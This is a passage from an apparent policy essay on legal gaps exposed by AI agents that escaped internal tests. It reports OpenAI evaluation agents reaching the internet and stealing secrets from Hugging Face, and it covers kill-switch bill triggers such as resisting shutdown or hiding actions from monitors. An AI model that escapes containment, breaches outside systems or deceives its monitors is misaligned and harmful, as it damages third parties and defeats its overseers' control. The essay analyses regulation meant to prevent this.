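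Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking offences generally require a person to intend the access or know about it, and OpenAI's staff apparently learned of this breach weeks later. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. One of the recommendations is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The prosecution would have to prove carelessness instead of intent.

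### Binding rules and their gaps

Some binding rules already apply elsewhere, but few of them were written with an escaped test agent in mind.

| Rule | Who has to report | What they report, and when | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of listed systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, other serious incidents within 10 or 15 | Mostly excluded |
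| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Unclear before release |
| US grid security standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | A compromise of important systems within an hour, an attempt by the end of the next day | Covers trials on grid systems, but not tests at an AI company |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Covered, but with a high threshold for harm |

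The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when its supplier intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and let a person halt the system in a safe state. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026.

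The phrase "safety component" doesn't clearly cover every agent that could disrupt infrastructure. An agent that schedules pumps might qualify because its failure could endanger people, though its supplier could argue that it only saves electricity. An office agent that reaches a control system almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because nobody intended it for that use. The Act's introductory text also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, even though a security agent can block network traffic that a plant needs to operate.

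The Act does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. That exception was written for planned trials that gather data about a product. It is a poor fit for a test in which an agent reaches a real company by accident, so a developer could argue that the Act did not cover the test.

The US grid standards come closer to a legal limit on connection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes them, federal regulators approve them, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. For the more important control systems, a utility has to define an electronic perimeter, send traffic through identified access points and give a reason for each connection it allows. A utility testing an agent inside the perimeter would have to follow the same rules as for any other software.

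These standards have no provisions specific to AI agents. For example, they require background checks for people with access to important systems, but such a check can't be run on an agent working through an approved employee's account. The standards also do not cover waterworks or most local distribution lines, and they impose no duties on an AI company whose agent gains access to a system.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house and to regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency office. But they have to report a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines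 a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

On the published facts, neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the Medicare breach clearly meets California's definition. None of these rules requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent entered. Data breach laws usually place duties on the organisation that held the data, and that organisation may not know that anyone took it.

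The UK relies on voluntary testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the country had not announced any mandatory pre-release tests.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to close some of these gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer a powerful AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would apply only if the computing used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices.

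These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event would count:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals an action, ability or intention from a monitor.
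- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last trigger is much broader than California's. An agent that disobeyed its operator in a power station could qualify even if nothing broke.

All four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the attack that prompted the bill. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation at the time. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and the model was unreleased. This second objection doesn't apply to all the agents, because a small share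 ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

It is also unclear whether the testing exclusion would cover OpenAI's test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once agents had reached another company. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI could argue that its test still counted. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion for a test as soon as an agent affects anyone outside it. Developers could still provoke bad behaviour in contained tests without reporting each instance.

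If a covered incident occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

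The order might come too late to contain anything. OpenAI's agents took their first secrets about 76 hours after reaching the internet, but a company could lawfully wait 15 days before reporting. A shutdown order also can't stop copies of a model that people have downloaded. The power would be more useful against a company that knows about a continuing problem and refuses to act.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would trigger such switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The bill names the official who decides, but the word "proportionate" leaves that official a lot of discretion. A mistaken shutdown could stop every service that depends on the model. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and could require AI companies to be able to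 move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model. The bill would not require a waterworks to keep staff who can run the pumps by hand.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

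Other bills overlap with it. Moran's proposed *AI Incident Reporting Act* would have developers report to the commerce secretary. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting, which could restrict laws like California's. In a later summary, one of its sponsors said the bill would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised text had followed.

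### Reporting near misses

High reporting thresholds keep the number of reports manageable, but they exclude most near misses. AISI's agents did no known lasting harm because several strangers were alert, and other laboratories could learn from that near miss before a similar one hurts someone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. A country could therefore require reports of serious incidents and invite confidential reports of less serious ones.

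In US aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator often waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A "failure to prevent" offence could discourage AI companies from reporting incidents if the evidence they volunteered helped to convict them. The kill switch bill is meant to preserve some incentive to report by reducing fines for voluntary disclosure and exempting nonpublic reports from freedom-of-information requests. But that exemption would also make it harder for victims and other developers to learn what happened.

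*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that developers define in advance which events count as incidents, notify a government agency promptly so that it can help contain the damage, and strengthen their defences afterwards. A definition agreed in advance might have helped OpenAI in June, when responders understood what the agents were doing but advised that the run could continue.

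### Should the law limit what agents may control?

Reporting helps after something has gone wrong, so it does little for harm that nobody can undo. A mandatory limit would apply earlier. For instance, a law could prohibit agents from sending commands to equipment that can kill people unless the plant has a separate safety system and a manual fallback that staff have tested. The argument for making such limits mandatory is that a company that follows voluntary advice spends money mainly for other people's benefit and may lose business to a rival that skips the precautions.

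A broad limit could slow down defenders, while attackers would ignore it. Hugging Face used agents to analyse thousands of recorded events in hours, and PM&C recommends that the Australian government use more AI in its own cyber defence. But most of this defensive work is reading logs and finding flaws, which doesn't require control of equipment such as a pump. The trade-off is harder for an agent that can cut network connections within seconds, because its speed makes it useful but leaves no time to correct a mistake.

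Lost efficiency could be a large cost too. In the invented example of a treatment plant, the agent was worth connecting only if its annual chance of causing a mass poisoning was below 1 in 2,500. If the true chance were far lower, a rule that kept such agents out of 1,000 plants would waste most of the $2 billion a year the agents could have saved. Nobody has enough operating experience to say whether a real agent's risk is below that threshold, so a temporary limit, with a date for reviewing the evidence, makes more sense than a permanent ban.

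A limit can also backfire by pushing work towards less careful operators. If careful operators fail at rate *p* and careless ones at rate *q*, and a share *s* of the forbidden work moves from the first group to the second, the limit increases the number of failures when:

*s > p ÷ q*

If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 where the work is done now and 1 in 50 where it would move, the limit does more harm than good once over 5% of the work moves. This is a serious objection to national rules on AI development, since a company can train and test its models in another country. Employees who lose an approved office agent may also start using an unapproved one on their own accounts.

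The objection is much weaker for a waterworks, which can't move abroad and whose owner is already known to regulators. The case for mandatory limits is therefore strongest where agents directly control fixed, dangerous equipment and weakest where they do office work that people can reverse. Tests of hacking ability fall in between. Developers could move them abroad, but requiring an independent check of the network connection before each test would add little work and would have caught the error behind Anthropic's incidents.

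Any of these rules would need inspectors who understand both AI agents and the equipment they control. After the Australian announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan.
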